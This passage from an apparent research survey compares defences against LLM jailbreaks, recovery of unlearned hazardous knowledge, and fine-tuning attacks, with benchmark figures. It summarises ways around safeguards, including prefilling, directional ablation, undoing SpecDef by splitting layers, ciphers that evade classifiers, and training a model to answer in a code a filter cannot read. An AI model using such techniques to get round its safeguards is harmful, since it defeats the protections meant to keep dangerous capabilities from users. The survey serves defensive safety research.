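| Objectives compete when the model answers | Strong evidence | Plausible, but needs tests with ordinary jailbreaks | Poor fit, because a willing model still meets the noise | Poor fit for NPO, which lowers an answer's probability without teaching refusal |

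## Which defences help against both kinds of attack?

If refusal and unlearning both leave a capability in the weights and only block access to it, developers can strengthen the block, make the block harder to remove with further training, keep the knowledge out of the model, or add a safeguard outside the model. No defence tested so far reliably stops all three kinds of attack: jailbreaks, prompts that recover unlearned knowledge, and fine-tuning. Latent adversarial training has helped somewhat against all three, but it only partly limits fine-tuning.

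### Unlearning harmful answers

Jailbreak prompts vary widely, but the harmful answers they produce are often similar. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, therefore trained models not to give those answers. They used 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, for training and another 100 for testing. Their method, Safe Unlearning, combines NPO's forget loss on harmful answers with ordinary training on refusals and harmless conversations. The training data included no jailbreak prompts.

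The table shows attack success rates on the 100 unseen requests for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Attack | No defence | Trained on refusals only | RMU | Representation rerouting | Safe Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten hand-written jailbreaks | 67.8% | 54.3% | 0.5% | 3.9% | 0.8% |
| GCG | 73% | 68% | 8% | 3% | 4% |
| PAIR | 80% | 69% | 9% | 7% | 15% |
| Prefilling | 87% | 88% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The paper's main claim is that 100 training examples can cut attack success on unseen requests from over 70% to under 10%. This holds for most of the attacks, but on Mistral 7B, PAIR still succeeded on 19% to 52% of requests against the three unlearning methods. The starting rates may be too high, because the team had trained the undefended models further on harmless conversations, which can weaken refusal.

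Zhang and colleagues call this spread to unseen requests a ripple effect. For example, a model that unlearns the steps for theft may also stop giving the steps for making a bomb. The researchers found that harmful answers cluster together in the model's activations, separate from harmless ones. Harmful answers also share phrases and steps, such as using a false ID. Making 100 of them less likely therefore affects many others. Safe Unlearning lowered the typical probability that Llama assigned to each token of an unseen harmful answer from about 58% to about 0.0002%.

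This looks more like broad suppression than removal. Some of what the model "unlearned" was ordinary wording, such as a phrase introducing a list of steps. The phrase's probability fell sharply after harmful requests but barely changed, from 0.934 to 0.928, after a question about business etiquette. The phrase contains no hazardous knowledge, so the model must have learned to behave differently in harmful contexts. Ordinary safety training with DPO produced a similar ripple effect with one choice of settings.

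The main experiments on representation rerouting did not include fine-tuning attacks, but Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues ran such attacks on a model protected by it (*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, 2024). After fine-tuning, jailbreaks succeeded 84.8% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training. For this defence at least, fine-tuning easily restored the harmful capability.

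Safe Unlearning can also make models refuse too much. It raised Llama's refusal rate on harmless requests that sound dangerous from 4.0% to 29.6%, while representation rerouting raised it only to 5.2%. After Safe Unlearning, Llama still gave useful answers to 97 of 100 harmless questions related to the unlearned material. The losses of related safe knowledge in WMDP++ were much heavier, but the 100 questions covered easier topics, such as how cash machines work.

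Open-ended requests were harder to defend against. Instructions for a particular weapon have fairly fixed steps, but a model can write a persuasive article supporting a false claim in many different ways, so there is no small set of answers to unlearn.

### Training against disturbed activations

Ordinary adversarial training searches for prompts that break a model and trains the model to refuse them. Latent adversarial training searches for harmful changes to the activations instead. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used a version that aims for a particular harmful answer. For a prompt $x$, a safe answer $y$ and a harmful answer $\tilde{y}$, it first finds the disturbance

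$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x) + \delta),\, \tilde{y}\big)$$

and then trains the weights $\theta$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x) + \delta^*),\, y\big)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the part of the model up to the disturbed layer, $g_\theta$ is the rest, and $\mathcal{L}$ is low when the model is likely to give the stated answer. The bound $\epsilon$ limits the size of the disturbance. The first step disturbs the activations to push the model towards compliance, and the second trains it to give the safe answer anyway. Many different prompts may change the activations in similar ways, so this training could protect against prompts that nobody has written yet.

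On the chat version of Llama 3 8B, the full defence cut the success rate of prefilling from 48.8% to 6.8%, GCG from 19.7% to 0.9% and PAIR from 8.9% to 3.3%. Refusal training alone cut prefilling to 13.5% and GCG to 3.9%, but PAIR rose to 14.3%. The full defence also included training against disturbances to the model's input vectors, so latent adversarial training may not account for all of the improvement. The full defence lowered the model's MMLU score from 63.8% to 61.3%, and the researchers still found ways to jailbreak the model by hand.

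Sheshadri and colleagues also tested latent adversarial training on unlearning. They made Llama 2 7B forget the Harry Potter books and then tried to bring the knowledge back with prompts. When the prompt included a summary of the books, the model's familiarity score was 0.116 without latent adversarial training and 0.039 with it, compared with 0.575 for the original model. Jailbreak prompts and questions in Spanish also recovered less of the knowledge when latent adversarial training was used. Adding it lowered the model's MMLU score by 1.7 points.

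Fine-tuning remained a serious problem. The researchers trained models unlearned on WMDP topics for up to 20 updates on just two forget-set examples. On average, this recovered 74.7% of the gap without latent adversarial training and 59.9% with it. For RMU, biology accuracy returned to 50.3% without latent adversarial training and 43.0% with it, but results varied so much across the three runs that this difference could be due to chance. All the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

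### Training against fine-tuning

TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) prepares a model for fine-tuning by simulating it. At each step of training, the developer fine-tunes a temporary copy as an attacker would, measures how much hazardous ability came back, and changes the original weights to make the attack less effective. If $A(\theta)$ is the model after a simulated attack $A$, training minimises

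$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_A\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(A(\theta))\big] + \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The first term is low if the attack fails, the second preserves ordinary abilities, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. For hazardous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues chose an $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ that rewards the attacked model for spreading its predictions evenly over many tokens, which kept working throughout the simulated attacks. The more obvious choice, rewarding errors on hazardous text after the attack, blocked only the first few updates before the attacker recovered.

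"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" reports tests of TAR on Llama 3 8B with up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning, most of them lasting hundreds of updates. After these attacks, average accuracy on WMDP biology was 35.2% for TAR and 64.9% for RMU, compared with 70.5% for the unprotected model. But TAR also lowered accuracy on other subjects by an average of 10.6 points across the three hazardous domains. TAR helped less with refusals. After fine-tuning, jailbreaks still succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for ordinary refusal training.

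TAR does not train against jailbreaks, and resisting fine-tuning does not necessarily protect a model against other attacks. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) shows that prefilling and directional ablation can get past defences built to resist fine-tuning. Both take fewer resources than fine-tuning, so an attacker would probably try them first. The paper proposes adding directional ablation to the safety training, which reduced the success of both ablation and fine-tuning attacks.

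### How far can developers slow relearning?

A fine-tuning attacker chooses the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. A defence can look strong if the test uses only a low rate. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, February 2026) varied the rate for ten earlier defences, including nine applied after pretraining. For some of these defences, the table shows how many updates they withstood before the model passed 60% accuracy on WMDP biology, or the final accuracy if the model did not reach 60%.

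| Defence | Learning rate $10^{-6}$ | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | $10^{-5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 30 | 20 |
| ELM | 120 | 33 | 23 |
| RMU | 55.8% after 510 | 40 | 30 |
| NPO | 50.6% after 510 | 66 | 40 |
| TAR | 30.7% after 510 | 126 | 66 |

TAR seems to have stopped the attack at the lowest rate, but at ten times that rate it delayed the attacker by only 46 updates compared with no defence. None of the ten defences prevented relearning at every rate the researchers tried.

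The test doesn't prove that all of the regained knowledge was hidden in the weights. The unprotected Llama model scored only 48.2% at the start, so training to 60% also taught it something, perhaps the test format. But the source of the improvement makes little difference to an attacker who wants a capable model.

Rosati and colleagues then built SpecDef, a defence that slows fine-tuning much more. If a developer multiplies part of a layer's weights by 10,000 and adds another layer that divides the result by 10,000, the model's answers stay the same, but a change to the added layer has 10,000 times the effect. Updates of normal size therefore break the model, and much smaller ones are too small for the computer to calculate accurately. SpecDef applies this idea to the directions in which a weight matrix stretches its input most. With a multiplier of 10,000, a model unlearned with ELM collapsed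 during fine-tuning at every learning rate they tested. SpecDef itself barely changed the model's general test scores.

They also proved that an attacker who understands the defence can undo it. If the largest stretching factor in any layer is $M$, the attacker can reduce it to $M^{1/k}$ by splitting each of the $n$ layers into $k$ layers, which adds at most $(k-1)n$ layers. With $k = 3$, a factor of one million falls to 100. The resources needed grow only in proportion to the size of the enlarged model. In an experiment on a small model, undoing a multiplier of 100,000 required about four times as many parameters, and undoing one of ten million required about ten times as many.

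The proof relies on standard assumptions about networks and covers a broad class of methods that work by slowing training. The researchers conclude that such methods can prevent customers from accidentally removing safeguards and deter attackers with little skill or money, but cannot guarantee security against a determined attacker.

A newer defence, BECON, has the same limit in practice. It flattens the model's response to harmful training data, so that each update makes little progress, and makes that response uneven across directions, so that a learning rate is harder to choose. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on harmful examples. After five passes through the data, the model protected by BECON gave harmful answers to 1.0% of malicious prompts, compared with 42.6% for TAR. After 100 passes, the rates were 52.5% for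 BECON and 54.9% for TAR.

Nguyen and colleagues also added BECON to NPO on Zephyr-7B. Fine-tuning on 60 forget-set samples raised biology accuracy to 63% with NPO alone but only 36% with BECON added. This is a large improvement against small fine-tuning attacks, but they acknowledge that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning and does not prevent it.

### Keeping the knowledge out from the start

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* argues that suppressing outputs can be enough to stop a model from reciting copyrighted text, but that hazardous knowledge requires true forgetting, which none of the methods it reviews achieve. A developer who trains a model from scratch can instead try to prevent it from learning that knowledge.

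O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each of filtered data. Their strong filter for hazardous biology used a blocklist and removed 8.42% of documents from the main phase of pretraining and 9.36% from the final phase. Weaker filters checked documents in several stages. They also combined filtering with circuit breakers and latent adversarial training, and reported that a model with all three had the best resistance to tampering at the time.

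In the tests by Rosati and colleagues, a strongly filtered model withstood fine-tuning longer than any model that had unlearned the material after training. At a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-5}$, it needed about 126 updates to reach 60% on WMDP biology, compared with 66 for TAR. The filtered model came from a different model family, so the comparison is rough. Its starting score of 40.8% does not necessarily mean it knew the material, since always choosing the longest option would score 46%.

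Filtering the training data also helps against jailbreaks, because a model that complies with a harmful request cannot reveal what it never learned. However, the model can still use hazardous material that a user pastes into the prompt, and it may learn from documents that the filter missed.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, November 2026) adds active suppression to filtering. Glarou and Jaggi used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters. They used a classifier to rank the training documents by medical content, removed the highest-ranked documents, which made up 20% of the tokens, and kept the top quarter of these for suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they applied one step of gradient ascent on those documents.

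Gradient ascent often ruins a finished model, but here ordinary pretraining continued between the suppression steps and preserved the model's other abilities. The researchers measured resistance by counting how many tokens of medical papers an attacker had to fine-tune the model on before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model did.

| Model size | Filtering alone | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with DETER |
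|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

DETER's advantage over filtering grew from about 3 times in the smallest model to 20 times in the largest, even though the largest used weaker suppression. DETER's predictions on general text were almost as good as the unfiltered model's. Its predictions on biology, the closest subject the model was supposed to keep, worsened more than those on general text but less than those on medicine.

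The absolute numbers are less reassuring, because two million tokens is only about the length of a few hundred research papers and 0.01% of what the largest model saw in pretraining. Every model reached the unfiltered model's level within the attack budget. On medical questions, DETER also lost its advantage over a finer filter that removed individual medical tokens by the end of a longer attack.

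Another experiment shows why a model's score before an attack is a poor guide to its resistance. An optimizer, which computes each training update, keeps a running record of past updates. When ordinary training and suppression shared this record, the model looked far worse at medicine, but nearly all of the extra loss vanished within the first few fine-tuning steps. Keeping separate records gave similar or greater resistance and did much less damage to the model's performance in biology.

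Nobody yet knows whether DETER's growing advantage continues in models hundreds of times larger, or whether the method works for genuinely hazardous subjects. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that, without filtering, a larger model might have enough capacity to learn the medical knowledge despite the suppression. Both approaches also require a developer to decide before pretraining which subjects are dangerous, so they can't repair an existing model.

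### Filters around the model

A company that runs a model itself can also use classifiers to check each exchange. Anthropic calls its version constitutional classifiers, after a "constitution" that lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Language models generate training examples from this list, and the classifiers learn from these examples to tell a dangerous exchange from a harmless one on a similar topic.

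Such a filter can help against both kinds of prompt attack because it checks the answer's text for hazardous content, whether a jailbreak got past the model's refusal or a prompt brought back unlearned knowledge. The company can also update the filter without retraining the main model.

In the 2026 tests by Zhu and colleagues, Anthropic's latest classifier stopped most jailbreaks, but some ciphers and strings found by an automated search got through. This kind of search needs many attempts, so a company that watches for repeated blocked requests may be able to stop it early.

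A filter doesn't protect released weights, because it is a separate program and anyone who downloads the model can run the model without it. A company that offers fine-tuning can keep its filter running on each customer's private copy, but a customer might train that copy to answer in a code the filter can't read.

### Combining erasure with refusal

Unlearning often leaves a model giving gibberish or invented facts, while a refusal leaves the knowledge intact. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishable Deletion*, combined the two in May 2026. Their method uses a quantity called free energy, which they treat as a sign of whether the model knows an answer. If $z_v$ is the model's raw score for token $v$ before it converts scores into probabilities, the energy at that point in the answer is

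$$E = -T \log \sum_v e^{z_v / T}$$

where $T$ is a constant. High scores give low energy, which the researchers interpret as confidence. Training raises the energy on forget-set answers and keeps it low on retain-set answers. When the model later writes an answer with energy above a threshold, the system replaces it with a refusal.

On TOFU's invented authors, the new method detected every question about forgotten material, both with and without jailbreaks. An alternative that relied only on prompt instructions fell from 72% to 49% under attack, but a separate detector also did well, falling only from 96.8% to 95.6%. On WMDP, the new method reduced Zephyr-7B's biology accuracy from 64.6% to 25.7%, but also lowered its MMLU score by about 6 points. Translation and relearning had little effect in further tests on TOFU.

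A model could in principle meet the energy target without forgetting anything, because subtracting the same number from every raw score raises the energy by that number but leaves the probabilities unchanged. Yang and colleagues also measured how much of the forgotten answers they could extract, and those results improved, so training did change the model's behaviour in practice. But someone with the weights can skip the replacement step and attack whatever knowledge remains. The relearning result therefore needs to be tested across learning rates, the same test that exposed the weaknesses of earlier methods.

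The table compares the defences by type of attack. "Untested" means that none of these studies reports a direct test.

| Defence | Jailbreaks | Prompts that recover unlearned knowledge | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning harmful answers | Strong against most standard attacks, weaker against PAIR and adaptive attacks | Untested for this use | Fails for representation rerouting, untested for Safe Unlearning |
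| Latent adversarial training | Large reductions, but manual jailbreaks remain | Helps in the Harry Potter test | Modest reduction in recovery |
| TAR | Not designed for them, and prefilling can defeat defences of this type | Little recovery in tests, but the model was badly damaged | Slows it, but withstood the whole test only at the lowest learning rate |
| SpecDef | No protection expected, because answers stay the same | No protection expected, for the same reason | Strong until an informed attacker undoes it |
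| BECON | Untested | Untested | Slows small attacks, fails against large ones |
| Filtering pretraining data | Leaves little hazardous knowledge to reveal | Little to recover, but users can supply the material | Slows it more than unlearning does |
| DETER | Untested | Untested | Slows it up to 20 times more than filtering, in models of up to 1 billion parameters |
| Classifiers around the model | Strong against most, but some ciphers and searched strings get through | Should help, but untested | No protection for released weights |
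| Erasure combined with refusal | Untested on ordinary harmful requests | Strong on invented authors | Promising on invented authors, untested on hazardous knowledge |
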